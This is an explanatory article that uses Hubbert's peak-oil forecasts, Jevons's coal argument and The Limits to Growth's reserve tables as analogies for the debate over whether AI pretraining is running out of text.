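# Peak oil and other resource-exhaustion forecasts as analogies for training data

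## Why do people compare training data with oil?

Peak oil is the point at which oil production reaches its maximum and begins a lasting decline. The American geologist M. King Hubbert made the idea famous with a 1956 forecast. Since about 2024, people in artificial intelligence have used a similar phrase, "peak data". Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that people have written. Some researchers think these companies have now used most of the text they can easily get.

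Both sides of that dispute over supply appeal to oil, one because oil is finite and the other because forecasts of its exhaustion kept failing. The slogan "data is the new oil" is older than either argument and usually isn't about supply. Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, trace it to the British entrepreneur Clive Humby in 2006, and complain that most people who repeat it mean only that oil and data are each the essential resource of their era.

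### Pretraining and tokens

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in setting them. The program takes in a stretch of text from a very large collection and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After "The capital of Peru is", for instance, the adjustment makes "Lima" more probable. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. On average, a token is about 0.8 of an English word, so an article of 1,000 words contains about 1,250 tokens.

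Text for pretraining needs no labels, because the model learns to predict the next word, which the text already contains. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that much of pretraining's strength was that natural text is plentiful and developers need not think hard about which of it to include. He described pretraining as a recipe that combines compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and data in a network of a certain size, and said that increasing all three gives a better model. Companies loved this recipe, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research may turn up nothing.

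The recipe ties data to compute. The compute for a training run rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer with a hundred times as much compute could use it all on a larger model, but a large model trained on too little text tends to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. If the developer scales the model and the dataset equally, using a hundred times the compute requires ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

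Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times what a person encounters by adulthood. Much of the early supply came from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, which provided around 80% of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*.

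A count of tokens doesn't measure their quality, which matters a good deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, improved text collections gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning the same test results required a twelfth of the compute. Improved model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. These runs were tiny by commercial standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold for models at the scale of ChatGPT.

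### Sutskever's "fossil fuel"

Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver, while accepting an award for a paper he had co-written ten years before. According to Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". Compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". In the longer transcript, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines all add to compute. He added that one could even go as far as to say that data is "the fossil fuel of AI", because it was created somehow, people now use it, and there will be no more.

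The comparison seems to rest on two features of fossil fuels. They formed through a process that had nothing to do with their present users, and people use them faster than that process can replace them. The web fits the first feature well, since people spent decades writing forum posts and encyclopaedia entries with no thought of training a model.

The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change* reported that he believed existing data could still take AI further. He did not predict that AI would stall, and he named some ways past the limit. The Decoder lists them as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and more compute when a model answers a question.

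Eleven months later, in November 2025, he told Patel that data was still "very clearly finite", but he was less specific about when pretraining would run out of it, saying only that this would happen "at some point" in the future. He had noticed talk online that the makers of Google's Gemini had found a way to get more out of pretraining. He also gave a reason for moving on that was unrelated to supply, which was that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. In August 2026, with his new company Safe Superintelligence reportedly close to releasing its first model, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described Sutskever as silent.

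OpenAI's own figures give Sutskever's forecast mixed support. In late 2026 the company published scores for how well its models predict text held back from training (lower is better). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was looking ahead to models scoring 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The long flat stretch roughly fits Sutskever's talk. The later improvement is harder to reconcile with pretraining having reached its end, unless the method had changed too much to count as pretraining "as we know it". OpenAI attributes the improvement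 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The scores do not show how much new text went into the later models, and Mowshowitz notes doubts about whether they are comparable across models.

### Ferguson and Levin's answer from history

The historian Niall Ferguson and John-Clark Levin made their case in *Time* in August 2024, four months before the Vancouver talk. They argued against sceptics who said that a lack of data would soon halt AI. They accepted the comparison with oil but drew the opposite lesson.

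The comparison draws on a point credited to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that oil deposits differ greatly in how hard and expensive they are to extract and refine. Light crude near the surface gushes out of a hole in the ground. Other oil lies very deep, or in shale that producers must fracture or heat. Before the 1973 embargo, oil was cheap and only the easy sources were profitable. When prices soared in later decades, producers had a reason to pursue the difficult ones.

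They argue that data vary in the same way. Some come as clean, labelled files that are free to download, while others are badly scanned handwriting, raw video with no description of what it shows, or records behind a password. Ferguson and Levin cite estimates that search engines cannot reach between 96% and 99.8% of online data, and that collections such as the Smithsonian's and the UK National Archives' remain about 90% undigitised. Some information, such as the hand motions of surgeons, is not currently captured at all. AI had few commercial uses for years, so companies sensibly took only the cheapest data. That changed after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Millions of people now pay around $20 a month for a chatbot, and a model that could reliably draft contracts or diagnose illness would earn far more. Companies with such revenue in prospect can afford expensive data, and OpenAI had already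 spent hundreds of millions of dollars on licences. Ferguson and Levin also expect synthetic data, and models that learn more from less data, to play the part that alternative energy plays for oil.

They openly concede that the industry is about to run out of *cheap* data. Their argument therefore depends on whether the expensive kind is plentiful, useful and worth its price. The percentages do little to settle that, because they cover data of every sort, including private cloud storage, and don't show how much is text, how much repeats text that developers already hold, or how much its owners would ever release. A similar estimate from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds networks for sharing private data, has the same weakness. OpenMined estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, with more than 180 zettabytes (180 thousand billion billion bytes) untouched. A hundred trillion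 tokens of English, at roughly five bytes each, equal about three billionths of that total, so the share would look minute even if developers had already trained on every page worth using.

There is better evidence that buyers will pay. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell specialised datasets, expects AI companies to need more than $100 billion of targeted data collection in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. This is a seller's forecast, and it mostly concerns expert work made to order for particular skills rather than the bulk text used in pretraining.

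### The objection that text is renewable

Hugh Logue, an analyst at Outsell, rejects the comparison altogether in *The Fallacy of Peak Data*. Outsell advises owners of content on licensing it to AI companies. Logue argues that oil is finite, while content is "renewable like wind" because publishers and information providers keep producing it. He points to the proprietary collections of firms such as RELX, Bloomberg and Wolters Kluwer, and to more than 70 publicly announced licensing deals. He thinks the only shortage is of AI companies willing to pay for content.

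Outsell earns money when they do pay, and its article ends by inviting readers to call for help with their licensing strategy. Ho and OpenMined have a stake in the related claim that plenty of untapped data remains. So the figures need checking, and Outsell gives none for the most important comparison here, between the number of tokens publishers add each year and the number developers want.

Logue is right that people keep writing, so Sutskever's statement that data "is not growing" is false if taken literally. He needs the weaker claim that text grows much more slowly than compute, which the wind comparison does not refute. A turbine never uses up the wind, but it cannot draw more power than the wind carries past it. Similarly, a supply of text that grows by a few per cent is little help to a developer who wants ten times as much next time. Logue partly accepts this. He says that exponential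 progress from mass collection cannot last, and he expects AI to improve at "a more measured pace" on smaller amounts of better material.

### Three meanings of exhaustion

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "exhaustion", which can mean three things. The first is that none of the resource is left. Elon Musk made this claim about data in 2025, when he said that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" (quoted by OpenMined). The second is that output has passed its maximum, a claim Hubbert made famous for oil and one that allows for decades of further production. The third is that more can be obtained only at a higher cost.

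Ferguson and Levin make the claim about cost, and Outsell, OpenMined and Ho make essentially the same one. Sutskever's position is less clear. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying in Vancouver that "now we've run out", which would match Musk's claim. But the CEOInterviews transcript and The Verge both have "peak data" at that point in the talk, and he thinks existing data can take AI further, so he is unlikely to think it is gone. His 2024 claim is closest to the one about a maximum, that the supply has stopped growing and will not start again. By 2025 he was forecasting that pretraining would one day run out of fresh data.

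In oil forecasts, the peak is the maximum number of barrels produced per year. The nearest equivalent for text would be the maximum number of previously unused tokens that developers add to their collections per year. These yearly additions could peak and fall to zero while every token already collected stayed available, because training on a text does not use it up.

The claims about a maximum and about cost can both be true, and cost may explain the maximum if output falls because the remaining supply is too expensive. Ferguson and Levin therefore have a direct answer to Musk, but they have one to Sutskever only if the more expensive data are abundant and affordable enough for pretraining to keep growing.

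### Resources and reserves

Geologists and mining companies distinguish three quantities that the debate about training data tends to conflate. A resource is all of a material that exists in a form someone might one day extract. A reserve is the part that companies know about and can extract profitably at current prices with current methods. The ultimately recoverable resource is an estimate of everything companies will ever extract, including what they have already extracted.

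Suppose that companies have already pumped 20 million barrels from an oil region, and that another 100 million, the remaining resource, are still in the ground in extractable form. The companies know of 30 million that they could extract profitably at today's price of $50 a barrel, and these are the reserve. A geologist expects new discoveries, better methods and higher prices to add another 25 million before the companies abandon the region. She therefore estimates the ultimately recoverable resource at 75 million barrels, the sum of the 20 million already pumped, the 30 million in reserve and the 25 million still to come.

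If the price now rises to $80, perhaps 10 million barrels of known oil that were too expensive to extract become profitable. The reserve grows to 40 million barrels, although nobody has discovered more oil. The geologist's estimate stays at 75 million because she had already allowed for this. Suppose the region produces 3 million barrels a year. An observer who divided the original reserve by that figure would have wrongly predicted that the oil would run out in ten years.

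By these definitions, Ferguson and Levin use the wrong term when they say that the "proven reserves" of expensive data are orders of magnitude larger than what companies have used. Undigitised archives and locked corporate databases are a resource, because no one has shown that collecting most of them would be profitable or that their owners would allow it. Ferguson and Levin are in effect predicting that high prices will turn this resource into a reserve, as high prices did for shale oil.

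Ferguson and Levin conclude that nobody should bet on AI failing for lack of data, because new extraction methods proved generations of peak-oil forecasts wrong. But the failure of past exhaustion forecasts is not enough to show that this one will fail too. Each of those forecasts failed because companies found more of the resource, learned to extract more from what they had, or lost customers to substitutes. The inference holds for text only if the same causes apply to it.

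## What did the peak-oil forecasters predict, and what happened?

Hubbert, chief consultant for general geology at Shell's research company, made his forecast at an American Petroleum Institute meeting in March 1956, when American oil output was still rising. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) put the US peak at about 1965, or about 1970 if the country had much more oil than he thought. Output peaked in 1970, declined until 2008, then recovered and passed its old record in 2018. People still disagree about whether he was right.

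### How Hubbert drew the curve

Hubbert began with growth rates. US crude output grew by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so they would have raised output from 100 million barrels a year, the US figure for 1903, to about 100 billion, which no finite resource can support for long. Rapid growth also made the industry's long history a poor guide to its future. The country took 80 years to produce the first half of the oil it had extracted by the end of 1955, and only 16 years to produce the second half.

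Hubbert relied on two facts to extend the graph of annual oil production into the future. Production starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone. The area under the curve is the total amount produced, so the area under the complete curve cannot exceed the ultimately recoverable resource. These facts do not determine the curve's shape, and Hubbert wrote that production could pass through "one or several maxima" before it returned to zero.

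Hubbert therefore needed an estimate of the total amount of oil that the United States could produce. L. G. Weeks, of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, had put it at 110 billion barrels for the country's land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery practices had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. He counted only crude oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use", which recovered about a third of the oil underground.

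Hubbert then drew the curve on a grid where each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. The area under the whole curve could be no more than six rectangles, or 150 billion barrels. Producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels by 1 January 1956, which used up slightly more than two rectangles. Fewer than four remained for the rest of the rise, the peak and the decline, and the decline had to be long because ageing reservoirs release their oil slowly. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions and peaked much later than 1965.

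Hubbert then supposed that his total was 50 billion barrels too low, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* calls this addition arbitrary, and his paper gives no geological reason for it. The curve now had to fill eight rectangles on his graph instead of six, which moved the peak to about 1970.

Hubbert drew the curves in his 1956 paper by hand. The paper contains no equation for them and no rule that production peaks when half the oil is gone, though later writers usually describe the Hubbert curve as a symmetrical bell that peaks at that point. Hubbert wrote only that production must fall "at a rate comparable to its earlier rate of growth", which gives a roughly symmetrical shape. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, notes that Hubbert adopted a formal equation, the logistic, only in later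 work.

### Why a third more oil moved the peak so little

The logistic equation describes growth that is exponential at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling. For oil, it is

Q(t) = U / (1 + exp(−k(t − t_peak)))

where Q(t) is all the oil produced up to time t, U is the ultimately recoverable resource, k is the rate at which production grows at the very beginning, and t_peak is the date of the peak. When t equals t_peak, the exponential term is 1, so Q is exactly half of U. Annual production is kQ(1 − Q/U), and its maximum is kU/4.

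Rearranging the equation gives the date of the peak:

t_peak = t + ln(U/Q − 1) / k

The quantity U/Q − 1 is the ratio of the oil still to be produced to the oil already produced. At the start of 1956, Q was 52.5 billion barrels. A k of 0.065 fits reasonably well. It gives an annual output at that date of 2.2 billion barrels for the smaller total and 2.5 billion for the larger, and actual output in 1955 was 2.42 billion.

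If U is 150 billion, the ratio is 97.5/52.5, or 1.86. Its natural logarithm is 0.62, and dividing by 0.065 gives 9.5 years, so the peak comes 9.5 years after the start of 1956, in mid-1965. If U is 200 billion, the ratio is 2.81, its logarithm is 1.03, and the peak comes after 15.9 years, at the end of 1971. A third more oil delays the peak by a little over six years. In Hubbert's hand-drawn curves, the gap is about five years. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* uses a growth rate of 6% for both curves, which makes the gap nearly seven years.

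The delay is short because the peak falls at the halfway mark, so an extra 50 billion barrels moves that mark by only 25 billion, from 75 billion to 100 billion. By the late 1960s the country was producing about 3 billion barrels a year, and at that rate 25 billion barrels last about eight years. The actual delay is a little shorter because production grows faster on the higher curve, so cumulative production is already almost 5 billion barrels past the 75 billion mark by mid-1965.

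In the formula, with k at 0.065, each doubling of the ratio of remaining oil to produced oil postpones the peak by 10.7 years. Similarly, if demand for text grows exponentially, each doubling of the stock of text postpones its exhaustion by only a roughly fixed number of years.

### What happened in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reports in *United States produces more crude oil than any country, ever* (2024) that US crude oil output peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and fell to 5.0 million in 2008. These figures include condensate, a light liquid that often comes up with natural gas. The decline was uneven, and the US Department of Energy records a smaller peak of 8.97 million in 1985.

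From 2009, producers increasingly used horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing to extract tight oil. U.S. output more than doubled in ten years, reaching 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, which EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) lists as the first annual figure above the 1970 record. Output dipped during the pandemic and then rose again. EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) gives 13.6 million barrels a day for 2025, about 40% more than in 1970.

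If natural gas liquids such as ethane and propane are counted, US petroleum production passed its 1970 high four years earlier, in 2014, according to the US Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019).

Excluding tight oil, US crude production has not set a new record. The United States produced 13.2 million barrels of crude a day in 2024, and EIA's *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations* attributes 8.9 million of that to tight oil. The remaining 4.3 million is less than total US output at its 2008 low. Production of the kind of oil Hubbert had in mind therefore never recovered from the decline that began in 1970.

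US oil output, excluding tight oil, declined far more slowly than Hubbert's curves predicted. With a total of 200 billion barrels and a k of 0.065, the logistic equation gives 2.8 million barrels a day in 2008, when actual output was 5.0 million, and 1.1 million in 2024, about a quarter of actual output excluding tight oil. Some of the difference is oil from Alaska's North Slope, discovered after 1956. Hubbert had said that better recovery would probably make the decline less steep without changing the date of the peak, and that part of his forecast was fairly accurate.

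### What happened in the rest of the world

Hubbert's paper also had a curve for world output. He estimated total recoverable oil at 1,250 billion barrels, assumed that output would peak at about two and a half times its 1956 rate, and predicted that the peak would come in about 2000. His estimate of the total was much too low. By the end of 1997, producers had extracted about 800 billion barrels, well over half of his estimate, and output was still growing.

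Two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, revived interest in peak oil with a forecast, "The End of Cheap Oil", published in *Scientific American* in March 1998. They counted only conventional oil, which excluded heavy oil, tar sands and shale. They thought published reserve figures were unreliable, partly because six members of the OPEC cartel had raised theirs enormously in the late 1980s without major discoveries to match. Instead, they used a commercial database of about 18,000 oil fields and took the median estimate for each field, the amount it was as likely as not to yield. When a company had revised its estimate for a field, they assigned the revision to the year the field was discovered. By this method, world discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and fallen ever since.

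They concluded that 850 billion barrels remained in known fields and that explorers would find another 150 billion. Adding the 800 billion already produced gave a total of 1,800 billion. At the then-current rate of 23.6 billion barrels a year, cumulative production would reach half of that total, 900 billion, in about four years. They forecast that output would begin to decline before 2010.

Campbell and Laherrère allowed for 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over the following 60 years, an average of nearly 12 billion a year, whereas American tight oil has supplied at most just over 3 billion barrels a year. But they doubted that companies could develop unconventional sources quickly enough, and their graph showed combined conventional and unconventional output starting a lasting decline within ten years.

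Eleven years later, the UK Energy Research Centre published a more cautious assessment, *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), which reviewed the evidence that depletion would limit the supply of conventional oil before 2030. About 100 of the world's roughly 70,000 oil fields produced half of all crude, and most of the giant fields were old. Output from all producing fields was falling by at least 4% a year, so companies had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep production level, the equivalent of a new Saudi Arabia every three years.

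Published estimates of the ultimately recoverable resource ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, but Sorrell and colleagues found that a wide range of assumptions put the peak between 2009 and 2031. As with Hubbert's extra 50 billion barrels, more oil made little difference to the date. They calculated that another billion barrels would delay the world peak by only a few days. At that rate, about 24 billion barrels, as much as Britain had ever produced, would delay it by a few months. They judged that a peak in conventional oil before 2030 "appears likely" and that there was "a significant risk" of one before 2020.

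Production of all liquids had not peaked by 2025, so Campbell and Laherrère were wrong on this measure. The usual source is the Energy Institute's annual statistical review, whose oil series includes crude oil, tight oil, oil sands, condensate and natural gas liquids but excludes biofuels (Our World in Data, 2026). The institute's chief executive said that oil reached a record high in 2025, with production up by 3.5% (Dalrymple, 2026). Consumption was 103 million barrels a day (DieselNet, *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy*, 2026). The EIA expects world crude output to fall by 3.7% in 2026, but it attributes the fall mainly to the conflict in the Middle East (Trend, *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027*, 2026).

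Conventional oil is harder to judge because the main statistical series combine it with other kinds, but a rough estimate is possible. According to Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* (2026), the Energy Institute puts the United States' share of the world's crude and condensate production in 2025 at 15.8%, which implies a world total of about 86 million barrels a day. Subtracting about 9 million of American tight oil leaves 77 million. The EIA's lower world total of 79 million leaves 70 million. Both remainders include oil sands and heavy oil. Campbell and Laherrère's figure for 1998 was equivalent to 65 million barrels a day, so conventional output in 2025 was probably close to that level or somewhat above it.

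This is compatible with a peak in conventional oil during the 2000s, as they forecast, followed by a slow decline, but not with the 1,800 billion barrels that they thought the world would ever produce. If conventional output had merely stayed at its 1998 rate, the world would have produced about 1,460 billion barrels by the end of 2025, four-fifths of that total. On a logistic curve, output at that stage is only about 60% of its maximum. Even 60% of all the crude produced in 2025, tight oil included, would be only 52 million barrels a day.

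How well the forecast by Sorrell and colleagues held up depends partly on whether tight oil counts as conventional. They defined conventional oil as crude oil, condensate and natural gas liquids, and excluded fuels made from oil sands and oil shale. Tight oil is ordinary crude in unusually dense rock, whereas oil shale contains a solid that producers must heat to turn into oil. Read literally, then, their definition includes tight oil, and conventional output did not peak before 2020. This does not make them wrong, since they had called such a peak a significant risk rather than the most likely outcome. It is too early to assess their judgement about 2030.

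### Was Hubbert refuted?

David Deming, a geologist at the University of Oklahoma, thinks Hubbert's theory was "effectively falsified" when US oil output began to rise in 2009 and passed its 1970 peak in 2018. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than the higher of Hubbert's two estimates of how much it would ever produce. Output in 2019 was more than six times what his higher curve showed for that year.

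As a test of Hubbert's totals and of the long decline that he drew, this is decisive. Tight oil isn't even necessary to the argument about totals. The country produced roughly 40 billion barrels between 2009 and 2021, so it had already extracted about 200 billion by the end of 2008, when there was still very little tight oil. By Hubbert's higher estimate it should have had nothing left, but it was producing 5 million barrels a day. (Alaska accounts for part of this too.)

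A revival in oil production based on new techniques does not contradict Hubbert's estimate, which covered only oil that companies could extract with the methods of 1956. Nobody could have produced tight oil in quantity with those methods. He treated other sources separately, listing 1,000 billion barrels in American oil shales, and said that the country need not run short of liquid fuels because it could make them from more abundant fossil fuels.

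But this defence makes the estimate much less useful as a forecast. A forecast of US oil production in 2019 has to account for the methods companies will be using in 2019. Hubbert considered better methods, and concluded only that they would not affect the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. That was a sensible judgement about the 1960s, but he had no comparable argument about the later decades, through which he extended his curves to zero.

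Deming also argues that the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert accepted that a production curve could have several peaks but then drew one with a single peak. The same paper included the example of Illinois, which had an oil boom after 1905, when geologists searched for fields by studying rocks at the surface. Glacial deposits cover most of the state, so they soon ran out of places to look, and output fell for 25 years. In 1937 explorers began using the seismograph, which detects structures underground. Production peaked again in 1940, about four times as high as the first peak by Deming's estimate, so a forecast based on fitting a bell curve to the first boom would have been far too low.

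Deming says that Hubbert seemingly dismissed or ignored this case and assumed without justification that the country would behave like Ohio, where output had peaked in the 1890s and had declined ever since. But Ohio's output in 2019 exceeded its 1890s level.

The charge is partly unfair, because Hubbert used Illinois, including its second peak, to show how his accounting worked. The Illinois State Geological Survey expected the state to produce about 4 billion barrels in all, including oil from unexplored deeper rocks and from flooding old fields with water. Producers had extracted less than half of this, so Hubbert concluded that a third cycle was still to come. The method can handle several peaks if the forecaster already knows about the oil that will cause them.

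Hubbert, however, gave no reason to expect the national curve to have only one peak. Campbell and Laherrère later offered a reason, that adding together many fields of different sizes and ages usually produces a bell shape. This works when the fields rise and fall at different times for unrelated reasons, but not when one new technique opens up deposits across the country at about the same time, as fracturing and horizontal drilling did. Sorrell and colleagues similarly criticize curve-fitting in general, saying that it cannot anticipate future cycles of production or discovery and that this had already led to "excessively pessimistic forecasts" of supply.

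Hubbert still got the date of the 1970 peak right 14 years in advance, but he was somewhat lucky. His total was too low and his curve too symmetrical, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the date of the peak. Putting the 239 billion barrels that the country had actually produced by 2021 into the logistic formula gives a peak in 1975, and any larger total gives a later one. Real output peaked earlier than a symmetrical curve would have, when the country had produced about 95 billion barrels, or 40% of what it had produced by 2021. Sorrell and colleagues found that most regions elsewhere also peaked well before the halfway mark.

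### Were his critics right?

Deming argues that the people who expected abundance were correct, and that the profession unfairly forgot them. He cites Richard Gonzalez, who wrote in 1957 that the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels a reasonable total. Another of these people was Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, Hubbert's main opponent, who expected human ingenuity to increase usable resources by an unpredictable amount.

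McKelvey also endorsed very large estimates. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which he called a colleague's estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative because it assumed that companies would recover only half of the oil underground. Hubbert assumed one-third, so the two men were partly counting different things. At one-third, the Survey's estimate would still be about 390 billion barrels.

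Applying Hubbert's formula to these critics' totals gives a rough idea of when oil production would peak, though the critics did not use the formula themselves. The table uses the same growth rate throughout.

| Assumed US total (billion barrels) | Origin of the estimate | Peak date by the formula | Peak output by the formula (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert, main estimate | mid-1965 | 2.4 |
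| 200 | Hubbert, higher estimate | end of 1971 | 3.3 |
| 300 | Department of the Interior, 1956 | end of 1979 | 4.9 |
| 590 | US Geological Survey, early 1960s | late 1991 | 9.6 |

The peak came in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, which is closest to Hubbert's higher estimate. The Interior Department's estimate of the total looks best. The country had produced more than 255 billion barrels by the end of 2025, and at the present rate it will pass 300 billion in the mid-2030s. The estimate of 590 billion may also prove right, but only after more than 60 further years at the present record rate. So Deming is right that some of the critics judged the total better than Hubbert. But an industry relying on their numbers would have misjudged when output would stop growing, which was the question that mattered most to it in 1956.

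The same distinction applies to Ferguson and Levin's remark that new extraction methods proved generations of peak-oil forecasts wrong. In the United States, those methods took almost four decades to reverse the decline in output and nearly five to restore its old level. An oil company making a fifty-year plan in 1956 would have done well to trust Hubbert's date for the peak, but a company still relying on his curve in 2005 would have missed the largest boom in the industry's history.

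### Was the warning useful?

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence and a member of the scientific committee of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, defends the forecasters on different grounds. In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), he concedes that they misjudged unconventional oil and got the date of the world peak wrong. He still thinks Hubbert's theory made correct predictions, presumably those for the United States, and gave "a valuable warning of difficulties to come". He thinks people abandoned it because it conflicted with the belief that economic growth can continue indefinitely.

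Usefulness is a looser test than getting a date or a total right, and Bardi doesn't say how a forecast could fail it. Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast does deserve some credit for expecting steep price rises, since oil reached a record price in July 2008. But a price spike can have many causes, and oil's price has fallen sharply several times since, briefly going below zero in April 2020.

Bardi claims that economists rejected the theory for ideological reasons. Deming similarly attributes Hubbert's pessimism to his youthful involvement in Technocracy, a 1930s movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. Neither claim helps determine whether the forecasts were accurate.

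Bardi and Deming also disagree about how the warnings affected policy. Bardi says that decision-makers ignored them, while Deming says that governments believed them and wasted money on alternatives to oil. They seem to be thinking of different periods. Deming's main example is President Jimmy Carter, who told Americans in April 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil production could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years. By 2018, world output had risen by more than 50%. Bardi is writing mostly about the years after 1998, and Sorrell and colleagues support his account of that period, observing in 2009 that the debate had had relatively little influence on energy policy and that most governments showed little concern.

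## What happened to forecasts that coal, metals and other materials would run out?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons made an argument about coal similar to the one Hubbert made about oil 91 years later. He calculated that if British output, about 84 million tons in 1861, kept growing by 3.5% a year, the country would be mining 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had about 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface, and mining at that rate of growth would exhaust it before 1970.

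Jevons expected miners to dig deeper as they used up the shallow seams, which would make coal more expensive and slow the growth of British industry long before the coal was gone. Countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States, would then overtake Britain. He considered petroleum as a replacement but thought its supply was even more limited.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons. In 1961 it was about 190 million tons, 7% of the figure Jevons had calculated. The last deep mine closed in 2015. Jevons was right about the United States and that growth would stop within a century. But Britain has mined only about 25 billion tons since 1861, less than a third of Hull's estimate, so most of its coal was still in the ground when mining stopped.

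### The reserve table in *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known forecasts about metals come from a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. In *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues (1972) divided the known world reserves of 19 minerals and fuels by current annual use. The result, which they called the static reserve index, was 11 years for gold, 13 for mercury, 23 for zinc, 31 for oil, 36 for copper and 420 for chromium. They then assumed that use would keep growing exponentially, which made most of these periods much shorter.

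Readers still disagree about whether this table was a forecast. *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, in the magazine Reason, treats it as one and lists how soon the modellers calculated that copper, lead and other reserves would run out. Jancovici, in *The limits to growth*, objects to the common claim that the book predicted oil would run out in 2000. He says the table only recorded what was known in 1970.

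The book gives some support to each reading. It warns that actual availability would depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index could express. But it also says that exponential growth cut the "probable period of availability" of aluminium from 100 years to 31, and readers had some reason to take that as a forecast. The section also opens by quoting a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the end of the century. *Resource shortage* (Goff, 2025) reports that in 2020 the world had enough uranium reserves for 113 years at that year's rate of production. Zinc reserves would last 21 years, almost the same as in 1970, although production had doubled.

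Meadows and colleagues forecast that in 100 years, or by about 2072, most of the important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly" if demand kept growing exponentially. They based this on a computer model that allowed for poorer ores, better mining technology and substitution. In their run for a metal like chromium, the price stays low for decades because technology keeps up with the falling quality of the ore. Later, technology can no longer offset the rising costs, and users switch to other metals. After 125 years about 5% of the original supply remains, at a prohibitive price. Doubling the reserve extends this period by only 20 years.

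Steven Sorrell, who led the UK Energy Research Centre's 2009 assessment, complained in *Science in Parliament* that year that the book had ignored substitution and technical change. That is true of the book's table but not of its model. Three US Geological Survey scientists, Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), say in *Mineral Resources* that the book treated known reserves, or some multiple of them, as "all there is". This criticism applies to both the table and the model, because the model's chromium run starts with a fixed stock roughly equal to the 1970 reserve, and better technology only makes that stock cheaper to mine.

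The larger scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*, which also covered population, food and pollution, are mostly untested. The book calls them predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", according to Wikipedia's article on the book, and two of the three ended in collapse in the middle or later part of this century. Deming dates the predicted collapse to early this century, which would make the book look more clearly wrong.

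### Copper since 1970

The 1972 table gave the world's known copper reserves in 1970 as 308 million tons. Miners have since extracted roughly 700 million. Annual output rose from about 6 million tons in 1970 to 12.6 million in 1999, so they probably extracted about 250 million tons over those three decades. The International Copper Study Group, in *Long Term Availability of Copper*, puts production between 2000 and 2022 at 396 million tons, which alone exceeds the 1970 reserves. The three years since 2022 added almost 70 million.

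Yet the copper reserve is now more than three times as large as it was in 1970. Flanagan (2026) puts it at 980 million tons in *Copper*, the Geological Survey's latest annual summary. Mines produced 23 million tons in 2025, so the static index, the number of years the reserve would last at that rate, is about 43.

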